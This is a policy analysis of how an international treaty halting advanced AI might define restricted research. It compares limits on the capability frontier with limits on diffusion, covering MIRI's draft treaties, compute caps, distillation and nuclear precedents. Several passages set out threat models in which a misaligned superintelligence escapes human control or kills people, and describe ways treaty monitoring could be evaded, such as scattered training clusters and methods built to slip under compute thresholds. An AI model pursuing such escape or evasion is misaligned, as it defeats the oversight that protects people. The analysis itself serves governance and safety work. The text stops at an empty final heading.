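# Defining restricted AI research: limiting the best achievable capability or limiting how many can reach a given level

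## What the two definitions measure

Some researchers have proposed an international halt on the most dangerous forms of AI, in which states would forbid building systems much more capable than today's until someone knows how to build them safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one detailed draft. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits both the computing power that goes into new models and the research that makes models better. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

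Chips are physical objects, which arms control has long experience counting. Deciding which research to restrict is harder, and people who write about AI treaties often put the question off. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, but leaves open which research would be forbidden. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to halt AI if methods keep improving, but leaves the exact scope of the restrictions to others.

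A frontier-raising definition restricts research that would raise the best AI capability anyone can achieve. A diffusion-focused definition restricts research that would let more actors reach a capability someone already has.

### Why a cap on computing power is not enough

Progress in AI comes mainly from compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the processing power developers use to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. Algorithms are the methods, such as the model's design and the procedure for adjusting the weights. Data is the material the model learns from. Better algorithms or data can improve a model even when compute stays fixed, so, as Scher argues, controls on compute alone would allow progress to continue through the other two.

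Compute is the easiest of these to count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute cap is a treaty limit on that number for any single model. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a trillion trillion operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². Their cap is low by current standards. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵, and by 2025 an estimated 30 models had done so, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

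The cap relies on monitoring hardware. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) unmonitored, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, such a cluster would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Finishing sooner would require a larger cluster, which inspectors are more likely to find.

A given amount of compute yields more capability each year, so a fixed cap on compute allows more capability over time. Suppose some capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, a hundred times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the capability would come under the cap in a little over four years. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, which shortens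 the wait to two years. Its range is twofold to fiftyfold, and it calls the evidence shoddy. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives estimates of 16-fold and 60-fold. At 60-fold, the capability would come under the cap in about fourteen months.

A treaty body could respond by lowering the cap, but not indefinitely. Each cut means looking for smaller clusters, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies detecting hidden computing capacity as the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the threshold falls.

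In practice, the Chinese company DeepSeek has made progress even though export controls limited its access to the best chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.788 million chip-hours, against about 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek needed less computing largely because of better algorithms. However, its most helpful innovations work best at large scale, so a low cap would probably reduce their benefit.

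Estimates of "algorithmic progress" also include gains from better data. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of training compute, and the standard way to estimate it is to measure how much less compute developers need to match an older model. Cleaner or better-chosen training data also reduces the compute needed. One Epoch AI writer suspects that data accounts for much of the measured improvement, though he is not convinced that the figures support this. If he is right, a treaty that restricted only work on algorithms would miss much of the progress it was meant to stop.

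The 2025 draft also limits research. It uses "restricted research" to cover both controlled research, which is allowed but monitored by the authorities, and banned research. Scher later used the phrase for banned research only. The wider sense is more useful for thinking about definitions, because researchers can face inspection even for work that isn't banned.

### The frontier and the number of actors who can reach a level

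Imagine a single scale of general AI capability, and give every actor (a state, a company, a lone programmer) a score for the most capable system it can produce or obtain at a given time. Two quantities then describe the situation:

- F is the highest score that any actor has. This is the frontier.
- N(L) is the number of actors whose score is at least L. Diffusion is growth in N(L).

A frontier-raising definition restricts research that increases F. A diffusion-focused definition restricts research that increases N(L) for some stated L.

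The two quantities are not quite independent. N(L) is zero for every level above F, so a new record raises N(L) from zero to one for levels above the old record, up to the new one. People would not normally call that diffusion. To keep the two definitions separate, L should be a level that somebody has already achieved.

When L is below the current record, F and N(L) can change separately. Suppose there are five actors and last year's record score was 80. In one scenario, the leading lab trains a better model and keeps the model and the method secret. In the other, someone publishes a full recipe for reaching 80.

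| | Today | Secret record | Published recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Second lab | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Mid-sized company | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| University group | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Hobbyist | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **F** | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| **N(80)** | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The secret record raises F and leaves N(80) at two. The recipe raises N(80) from two to four (the hobbyist cannot afford the chips) and leaves F unchanged. A frontier-raising definition would restrict the work behind the record but not the recipe, while a diffusion-focused definition with L set at 80 would do the reverse.

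This holds only while the method stays secret. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that leading developers' methods spread through leaks, employees who change jobs, and rivals who discover them independently. Even if a method stays secret, competitors learn that the result is possible if the model is public.

### What the quantities leave open

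A diffusion-focused definition is useless until someone picks the level L. Almost any efficiency gain lets more people reach some level of some capability, including harmless ones. For example, computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and no treaty needs to limit who can do that. The choice of L also affects which work is restricted. In the table, N(95) is one in every column, so a rule that covered only level 95 would not restrict the recipe. The natural choice for L is the lowest level at which the drafters think a capability becomes dangerous in the wrong hands, but they would have to guess where that is.

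**Who counts as able.** Pilz and colleagues first count only actors who can train a model themselves, then consider other routes. A developer can sell access through an interface (an API) while keeping the model on its own machines, or it can publish the weights, which nobody can then take back. A thief can also steal the weights. N(L) varies greatly depending on which routes count, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 chips that may go into training a frontier model with the handful needed to run it. API customers depend on the developer's permission, so it seems reasonable to exclude them and count only actors who hold a model or could make one. On that count, publishing the weights of a strong model can raise N(L) more than any research paper, so a treaty meant to limit diffusion would need rules on release as well as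 research.

No single scale of capability exists. Pilz and colleagues separate performance, a hard metric such as a model's error on a test set, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world, which are more difficult to quantify. Developers can also tune a model to do well on published tests, so that its score overstates its capabilities. Scher adds that nobody can currently put a reliable upper bound on what a given model can do. F and N(L) are therefore useful for stating a rule's purpose, but an inspector could not measure them directly. This is a large part of why the drafts use FLOP instead.

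When a treaty capping training compute took force, F would be set by a model from before the cap, probably one trained with well over ten times the permitted compute. Developers who kept within the limit could then improve their models a great deal without breaking that record. A definition tied to F would restrict none of this work until a permitted model overtook the old leader, and by then the method for doing so would already exist. A drafter worried about new records under a treaty should therefore watch the capped frontier, the best capability anyone can reach within the compute limit, because it rises as soon as methods improve, well before F does.

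### Sorting proposals by aim

The closest match to F and N(L) in the literature is a pair of effects that Pilz and colleagues describe. As training becomes more efficient, reaching a given performance costs less, so more actors can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget yields higher performance (the performance effect). The access effect raises N(L), and the performance effect raises F when it applies to the actor with the largest budget. Because both effects follow from the same improvement, a lot of ordinary research will raise both F and N(L), although a secret record mainly raises F and a recipe for last year's model mainly raises N(L).

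It is therefore better to treat "frontier-raising" and "diffusion-focused" as labels for a rule's reasons than as mutually exclusive categories of research. A single text can serve both aims. The MIRI draft restricts both methods that would greatly increase capability and methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed. It also restricts some work for a third reason. Training a model across many scattered clusters, for example, would make violations harder to detect. The labels matter most where the two aims call for different restrictions, because a rule written for only one aim will allow work that a rule written for the other would stop.

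### Distillation

The two definitions differ most clearly on distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs or judgements of another (the teacher). *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review of the field, credits the method to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015. The teacher is typically large and expensive, and the student smaller and cheaper. With language models, the usual approach is to have the teacher answer many questions and train the student on the answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes smaller open models as routinely trained this way on the written-out reasoning of frontier models. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using about 3% of the teacher's training compute, not counting the compute already used to train the teacher.

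An ordinary distilled student model scores a little below its teacher. The teacher's owner already has the higher score, so F does not change, and a definition based on raising the frontier gives no obvious reason to restrict the work. But an actor who could not afford to train the teacher may be able to afford the student, and then N(L) rises for some L not far below the frontier. Distillation therefore looks central if the concern is how many actors can reach a level that others have already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* lists it among the reasons why followers may advance faster than leaders.

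Both halves of that contrast need testing. Students do not always perform worse than their teachers. Researchers have found that distilling a model into a copy with the same architecture can make the copy generalise better than the original. A student that can be trained within a compute cap might also raise the best capability achievable under that cap, even if it never approaches F. Meanwhile, plenty of distillation does not increase N(L). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation of frontier models into their "mini" versions. When a company does this with its own model and keeps the weights to itself, the number of actors who hold that capability does not change.

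## The dangers each aim answers, and the nuclear precedent

A drafter can limit F, the highest capability anyone has reached, or N(L), the number of actors who can reach level L. The right choice depends on what the drafter fears. People who want to restrict AI research worry mainly that a system will escape human control, that people will use AI to hurt others, and that inspectors will no longer be able to check a treaty.

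### Three dangers

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty mainly to prevent loss of control. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. An automatic training process sets the hundreds of billions of weights that determine a modern model's behaviour, and nobody knows how to adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligence built this way could kill everyone, either to stop people from building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

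If that fear is right, a single developer could cause the worst outcome. Let D be the level at which a system could escape control for good. The danger begins when F reaches D, and a second actor at D adds little to it. The natural response is a definition that restricts frontier-raising research. Diffusion still matters before anyone reaches D, because more actors near the frontier means more who might get there. If ten labs each had an independent 5% chance of reaching D in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 40%.

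Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, such as someone who asks a model for help with making a pathogen or breaking into a power grid, so the risk depends heavily on the number of holders. If one holder in a thousand would use a dangerous model to attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 1% with ten holders and 63% with a thousand. The proportion would probably rise as more people gained access, because the first holders are states and large companies with a lot to lose, and later ones include criminals. Misuse is the main reason to limit N(L).

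Wider access to strong models can also help defenders. A company can use one to find and fix flaws in its own software before a criminal finds them. Access helps less against a pathogen, and Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible case where attacking takes few resources and adequate defence is infeasible. They still treat misuse as the lesser danger, because they expect humanity to survive even an unprecedented catastrophe of that kind.

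The third worry is about the draft treaty's exemption for small clusters, which assumes that nobody can train anything dangerous on 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues point out that as methods improve, the threshold for monitoring must fall at the same rate. With a threefold improvement each year, it would fall below two chips after two years and below one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers. They doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

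The decline might not be smooth either. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of normal progress. A treaty body might get little warning of the next such invention.

So even someone who cares only about F has a reason to limit diffusion. Inspectors have one lab to monitor while an efficient method stays inside it. If the lab publishes the method, anyone with a few chips might be able to train a dangerous model unnoticed, and one of them might train a model more capable than any before it. Models can have the same effect as methods. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, since a model that does AI research could find better algorithms using only the chips needed to run it.

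### Stopping creation or stopping spread

Because a model takes far fewer chips to run than to train, stopping the creation of a dangerous model looks easier than stopping its spread. Before anyone trains one, inspectors can look for very large data centres. Afterwards, they have to watch every cluster that could run it, and Barnett thinks a dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small for the treaty to monitor.

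A developer who deleted every copy of the model would have no way to prove this to a rival state. The weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a single drive, and training leaves many copies behind because developers distribute the model across many chips and save versions as they go. If the developer had shared the weights with a small group, the authorities might step in before the weights spread further, but they could not verify that nobody had made another copy.

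While F is below L, N(L) is zero and there is no model at that level to leak, so a halt on creation protects against misuse as well as loss of control. Barnett concludes that avoiding the training of dangerous models would cost far less than containing them, and Scher and colleagues also want to stop before anyone trains one.

This is a good argument for a compute cap, but it is less useful for deciding which research to restrict, because methods are just as hard to recall as models. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, as he does the development or release of a dangerous model. The argument also assumes that training needs many chips. If efficient methods spread until ten chips could do what 10,000 do now, inspectors would have no large data centre to find. Preventing the creation of dangerous models in the future therefore depends partly on stopping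 the spread of methods today.

The argument also does not apply to levels that someone has already reached. A drafter who believes today's best models already give attackers serious help can only limit who gets them. For levels above F, it is hard to know where to stop. Barnett says nobody can tell what capabilities a system will have before training it, so he recommends acting early. That is sensible if the danger is extinction, but it also means forbidding some models that would have turned out harmless.

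### How nuclear law divided the two aims

One nuclear arms control treaty mainly limits who has the weapons, and another makes them harder to improve. The first is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), signed in 1968. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer the weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. In Article II, the other parties promise not to receive or make them. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covered the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. In the terms used here, the treaty tried to fix N at five.

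The NPT does very little to limit the best achievable nuclear capability. Article VI obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race, but it does not forbid the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from building better bombs in the meantime.

Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) forbids every party to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", with no exemption for states that already have nuclear weapons. The reason given in the preamble is that ending these explosions would constrain the "development and qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons. Diplomats call the spread of weapons to new states horizontal proliferation, and improvement by existing holders vertical proliferation. According to an *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* on the website of the Federation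 of American Scientists (FAS), the test ban constrains both.

The same analysis makes clear that the treaty does not prohibit designing new or better weapons, but it removes the usual means of finding out whether they work. A compute cap similarly forbids a large, detectable step on which improvement depends, without restricting theoretical work. The research restrictions in the MIRI draft go further than the test ban, since they would restrict the AI equivalent of weapons design.

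A test ban probably does more to hold back advanced weapons than to prevent a first crude one, so it is mostly, though not entirely, a limit on F. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that oversees the test ban treaty, said in AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) that any state developing a weapon would need to test it, and that everyone would know. This seems too strong for a simple design, since the United States had never tested the type of uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

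Both treaties are in trouble. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. The NPT's parties failed to agree on a concluding document in May 2026, as they had in 2015 and 2022. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the latest failure to a deadlock over Iran. The test ban has 179 parties, according to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but it has never entered into force because it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

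Yet states have carried out fewer than a dozen of the more than 2,000 tests since 1945 in the past three decades. A ban can apparently influence behaviour without legal force, although the end of the Cold War also gave the main testers less reason to continue. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

### Where the analogy fails

The NPT's inspections track uranium and plutonium. Article III applies safeguards to "source or special fissionable material", while Article IV commits the parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific information for peaceful uses. The drafters could encourage this exchange because a physicist cannot make a bomb without fissile material.

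Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare AI chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. They observe that the basic science behind the first atomic bomb was already public, and that the obstacle to building one was infrastructure. The comparison works for a developer who needs 10,000 chips today, but it works less well over time because better algorithms reduce the number of chips required. Weapon designers have also learned to use less plutonium, but the amount they need does not fall threefold every year, as the number of chips needed for a given capability does.

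Finished products differ even more, because a state that gives away a warhead has one fewer, whereas a developer who gives away a model's weights still has them, and the recipient can pass on further copies. An AI treaty that copied Article IV of the NPT and encouraged the exchange of general training methods could undermine its own compute cap. To protect the cap, the treaty would have to restrict information in a way that the NPT deliberately does not.

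The NPT exempts the five states that already had nuclear weapons. Other countries could tolerate this partly because each of the five feared retaliation, and because a bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it. A misaligned superintelligence might act without such a decision. A similar exemption for the first developers of superintelligence could make sense in a treaty against misuse, but it would not prevent loss of control, because the first system built could escape control.

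It would also be hard to get countries to agree to an exemption. Mark and Scher argue that restricting AI research would help American competitiveness, because governments do not want to give valuable intellectual property to rivals. That may appeal to Congress, but China would have little reason to sign a treaty that seemed to have this purpose. A rule that held back followers but let leaders advance would also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues fear that on the current course, one to ten people could control an aligned superintelligence. Their draft avoids much of this by stopping the leaders too.

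### Information that is "born secret"

The United States also restricts nuclear information directly, through the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act's Restricted Data category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy. In its booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, the Department of Energy explains that Congress wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

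Information usually becomes classified when an official decides to classify it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works outside government and has never seen a classified document. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, describe two cases. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, which Howard Morland had written from interviews and public material. The government argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction. The court later dismissed the case as moot, according to the encyclopaedia article *Born secret*,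 so it never produced a definitive ruling on the doctrine.

Phillips's design shows how restricting research that spreads a capability differs from restricting research that raises the frontier. The design did not raise F, since the United States had possessed much better weapons for decades. The reason to suppress it was that somebody else might have used it. The nuclear law also covers advanced designs, because it applies to a subject matter whether or not the information is new. An AI version could, for example, restrict all work on training general models more efficiently. Officials would not need to measure F or N(L), but they would restrict a lot of harmless work, just as the nuclear law covers information about producing energy.

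Mark and Scher regard the Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, but they expect free-speech problems under the First Amendment. Courts would treat a ban on publication as a "classic prior restraint" and presume it unconstitutional unless the government could demonstrate a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. If so, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model than stop a professor from publishing the method behind it.

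The existing doctrine may already cover some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue that an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, might itself be born secret if users could retrieve nuclear weapons information from it. With a closed model, the company can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. But Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information is the right approach. Phillips and Morland both worked from public sources, and AI models could let many more people do what they did. Phillips said that his design showed the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium. For AI, chips could be the material to safeguard during training, but there is hardly anything left to safeguard once someone has released a model that runs on a few chips.

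Mark and Scher note that there have been no widely publicised reports of a non-state group possessing a nuclear weapon. Secrecy may have contributed, but so may the difficulty of obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium, and it is hard to know how much secrecy helped.

### Do a few months matter?

Critics of AI non-proliferation say it can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at best. Open models already trail the best closed ones by only months, despite American restrictions on chips. The largest American developers hide their models' reasoning to make distillation harder, and Anthropic has cut off customers in China, but the gap has not grown. The critics add that Chinese companies have made real improvements of their own, and that shutting them out might push them to make more. They also think there is little left to hide, because the main training techniques are well known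 and a lab's job advertisements reveal much of its plans.

Developers can improve an existing model without a large training run by fine-tuning it, running it for longer on each problem, or writing better software around it. On this view, attackers would keep getting more out of today's open models for years, even if nobody released another. The critics would therefore focus on resilience, by giving defenders early and extensive access to the best systems.

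Scher and colleagues largely agree with the critics that unilateral restrictions are weak. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next actor caught up. They conclude that a halt has to be global, while the critics conclude that governments should prepare for strong AI to be everywhere. The critics' evidence comes from a world where everyone is still racing, and most of it concerns how quickly followers catch a leader that is still advancing. Under a global halt, the leader would stop and a compute cap would limit the followers' training runs. But techniques that are already public would remain available, and the gains from better software would continue.

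Secrecy can occasionally delay rivals by more than months. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues began withholding research that might help Germany to build a bomb. According to a history of American classification quoted by Mark and Scher, probably the most important paper indicated that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, of which they never obtained enough. But this is only one case, and it depended as much on a German mistake as on American secrecy. AI researchers can usually check a rumoured method with a small experiment, so a rival's mistake would be less likely to last.

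A lead of a few months helps more against some dangers than others, and in cybersecurity it could help a lot. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI systems can attack critical infrastructure that has not yet been secured, even if securing all of it eventually becomes possible. Defenders with a head start could shorten that period. A White House executive order of 2 June 2026 takes a similar approach. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, it sets up a voluntary 30-day process for reviewing very capable models, in which developers work with the government and "select trusted partners" to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The critics agree that a lead is useful if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities, but they object to policies that treat the lead as an end in itself.

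A delay of a few months would help less against biological weapons if good defences are not feasible, as Scher and colleagues suspect may be the case. It would help even less against loss of control. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last for decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to align a superintelligence. They think even a five-year pause might not be enough.

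## How treaty drafts and laws word the restriction

MIRI has published two draft treaties for a halt of this kind, and they define restricted research differently. One is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The other is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues.

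The drafts share much of their text, including the compute cap and the exemption for clusters of up to 16 chips. The main difference for researchers is in Article VIII. The version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website restricts improvements in training methods that would "improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Scher and colleagues' November draft restricts only improvements that would "significantly increase" capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute required. Research on training models with 5% less compute would be restricted under the website draft, but probably not under the November draft.

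### Which draft came first

The website draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is undated but probably older than the November paper by Scher and colleagues. According to a footnote in the draft, MIRI's governance team is working on proposals for governments that would rather start with smaller steps, and the November paper contains a staged plan of that sort. The website draft also dates the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court to 1988, while the November paper has the correct year, 1998.

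Both drafts define the phrase "methods used to create frontier models" in Article II, but only the website draft uses it in Article VIII. Most likely the drafters rewrote Article VIII in the other draft and left the old definition in place.

Scher and colleagues may have narrowed the restriction as they revised it. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and hope to do almost no damage outside AI, but they accept that the rule may have to be fairly broad within the field.

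### How far the main clause reaches

The opening words of the website's Article VIII give its aim as preventing research that "advances the frontier of AI capabilities" or makes the treaty harder to carry out. The conditions listed below them cover much more than frontier-raising research and verification. For example, a method that halves the cost of running last year's model would count because it improves the efficiency of "use", even though it lets more people run the model without raising F, the best achievable capability.

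The purpose clause does not seem to exempt such work, because the article covers research that meets any one of the listed conditions, and the wording of this condition is unambiguous. A lab could still argue for an exemption, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to read a treaty's terms in the light of its purpose.

The definition makes the clause broader. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* covers model architectures, optimizers (the procedures for adjusting the weights), data curation, data generation and training algorithms. It includes post-training (any further training after a model's first large run) but excludes techniques such as prompting that do not change the weights. Despite its name, the definition refers to the whole "broad set of methods used in AI development", so an official would not have to show that anyone had used a method in a frontier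 model. A better way of generating data for a small medical model could qualify. The website's Article IV allows special permission for medical technology and self-driving cars, but only for training runs, not research.

Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. It exempts work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive abilities.

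The draft sets no numerical thresholds for "significantly" or "dramatically". Scher and colleagues want the rule to stop steady gains in efficiency, sudden jumps like the transformer, and approaches other than deep learning that might need far less compute. "Dramatically" fits the jumps, but the steady gains come from many small improvements. Eleven methods that each cut the compute needed by a tenth would together match the threefold gain of a typical year, yet an official who judged them one at a time might allow all eleven. To prevent this, the treaty body would need to add up improvements over a period such as a year, which Article VIII does not require it to do.

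Scher and colleagues' commentary on the article is much broader than the article itself. They argue that the prohibition would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train" or more capable, including work on better algorithms for running models. This is close to the website wording, and the commentary may be older than the narrower text. A government deciding whether to sign would want to know which scope the drafters intended.

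The narrower wording is also harder to apply. The drafts limit FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a finished model will do, yet the November Article VIII requires officials to predict how much a method would add to models that nobody has trained yet. Under the website wording, they only have to judge that it would add something. Mistakes could have serious consequences for researchers, as both drafts call for penalties strong enough to deter and suggest that states consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

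### Clauses that protect the inspections

Several clauses in both drafts restrict research for reasons largely unrelated to how capable a new model would be. The table sorts the clauses by their main aim.

| Research or activity | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods that make models more capable | Any improvement | Significant increases toward superintelligence | Frontier |
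| Methods that make AI more efficient | Any gain in development, deployment or use | Dramatic cuts in the compute needed | Capped frontier and diffusion |
| Training spread over many sites | All | Only if it would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities | Verification |
| Training on consumer hardware | All | Not listed, though the notes suggest a similar addition | Diffusion, for the sake of verification |
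| Methods designed to evade the compute limits | Not listed separately | Listed | Verification |
| AI other than machine learning | All | Only if it would advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification | Frontier and verification |
| Making and designing better AI chips | All | All | Verification |
| Funding, teaching or publishing banned research | Forbidden | Forbidden | Diffusion |

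Training spread over many sites is the clearest case. Together, a hundred of the exempt 16-chip clusters could reach the compute cap in about a week instead of two years, if the slow connections between them didn't delay training. The project would still be illegal, because both drafts treat chips networked for a joint task as one cluster, wherever the chips are. But inspectors would have to find a hundred small rooms instead of one large building. At present the slow connections delay training a great deal, and the clause is meant to keep it that way.

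The chip clauses work similarly. Both drafts count operations rather than chips, and they measure the 16-chip exemption in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast uses up the allowance in half the time. Better chips would therefore not let a law-abiding developer train a more capable model, but they would help one who cheats. Scher and colleagues note that efficient chips draw less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. They also worry about new manufacturing methods, because tracking chips is feasible only while a few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips.

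These rules are diffusion-focused, but unusually, the clauses on scattered training and consumer hardware don't need a level L. They limit how many people could train models undetected, whatever those people intend.

Only the ban on sharing deals directly with the spread of knowledge. States may not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, or help others do it. The ban does not apply to controlled research or to methods that are already legal and well known. Neither draft's Article VIII prohibits releasing a model's weights.

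A broader definition also requires governments to watch more people. Both drafts would have governments keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, interview some of them and monitor their employment. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred who are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had 8 million users in April 2025. A rule against setting new records would mostly affect the 5,000 company staff, while a rule against cheaper training on consumer hardware could affect a large share of Hugging Face's users, since anyone with a gaming computer can do this research.

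### Distillation in the MIRI drafts

Neither draft mentions distillation by name in Article IV or Article VIII, but it still falls under the website wording. The student usually trains on answers that the teacher generates, so a better distillation method improves data generation, post-training, or both. It also makes AI development cheaper. A company developing a better way to shrink its own model into a "mini" version would be doing restricted research, even if the mini version were weaker than everything else the company sold.

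The clause covers only improvements, though, so distilling a model with a method from 2020 would not be restricted research under either draft.

Under the November draft, most research on distillation would be unrestricted. An ordinary student model scores below its teacher, so a better way to train one would not usually "materially advance toward ASI". One source of doubt is the draft's reference to methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed to develop "such systems", which could mean general-purpose AI systems or only systems approaching superintelligence. A new method for distilling a strong general model with a thirtieth of the usual compute would be restricted only under the broader reading. The narrower reading fits better with the rest of the article.

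The other phrase covers training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". That would seem to include distillation developed to get a forbidden level of capability from a permitted training run, but not the same experiments done to put a model on a phone. Inspectors would have to work out what the researchers intended, and the researchers would know to claim a permitted purpose.

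### How Article IV treats a student model

Article IV limits training runs, so it covers the use of distillation, while Article VIII covers research into it. Both drafts cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, require runs above 10²² FLOP to be reported, and set a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training runs. They count any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training.

Scher and colleagues explain that the lower limit is meant for older models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. The treaty could not stop people from running these models, but it could stop them from modifying the models heavily. A developer distilling a model could therefore use up to 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new student from scratch, but only a tenth of that to teach an existing open model to imitate a better one.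 The drafts do not settle how to count the compute that went into the teacher.

Neither limit would do much to stop someone from improving an existing model by training it on another model's answers, which is called distillation. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 100 billion weights could train on about 17 billion tokens before anyone had to report it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange averaged a thousand tokens, a model of that size could train once on the entire collection for just under 10²² FLOP, which would take 16 H100 chips about a week. The thousand-token average is a guess, and longer exchanges or repeated passes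 would push the total over the reporting threshold, but distillation on this scale is close to what both drafts leave unmonitored.

Above 10²², the November draft is stricter. Runs could use only techniques on a whitelist maintained by the treaty's technical body. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing. They would also see all the training code and data, so a developer would have trouble hiding that the data came from a teacher model. The website draft has no whitelist, and it lets a developer go ahead if the treaty's agency has neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days.

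Scher and colleagues thus loosened the rule on research but tightened the rule on training. A researcher could invent a slightly better distillation method and publish it, but nobody could use it in a large training run until the technical body had added it to the list. If the technical body listed distillation in general, companies could distil models up to the compute limits. Otherwise, they could distil only in runs below 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would also look for unlisted methods, because a novel method in a declared run might be evidence of banned research.

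### Who can change the definition

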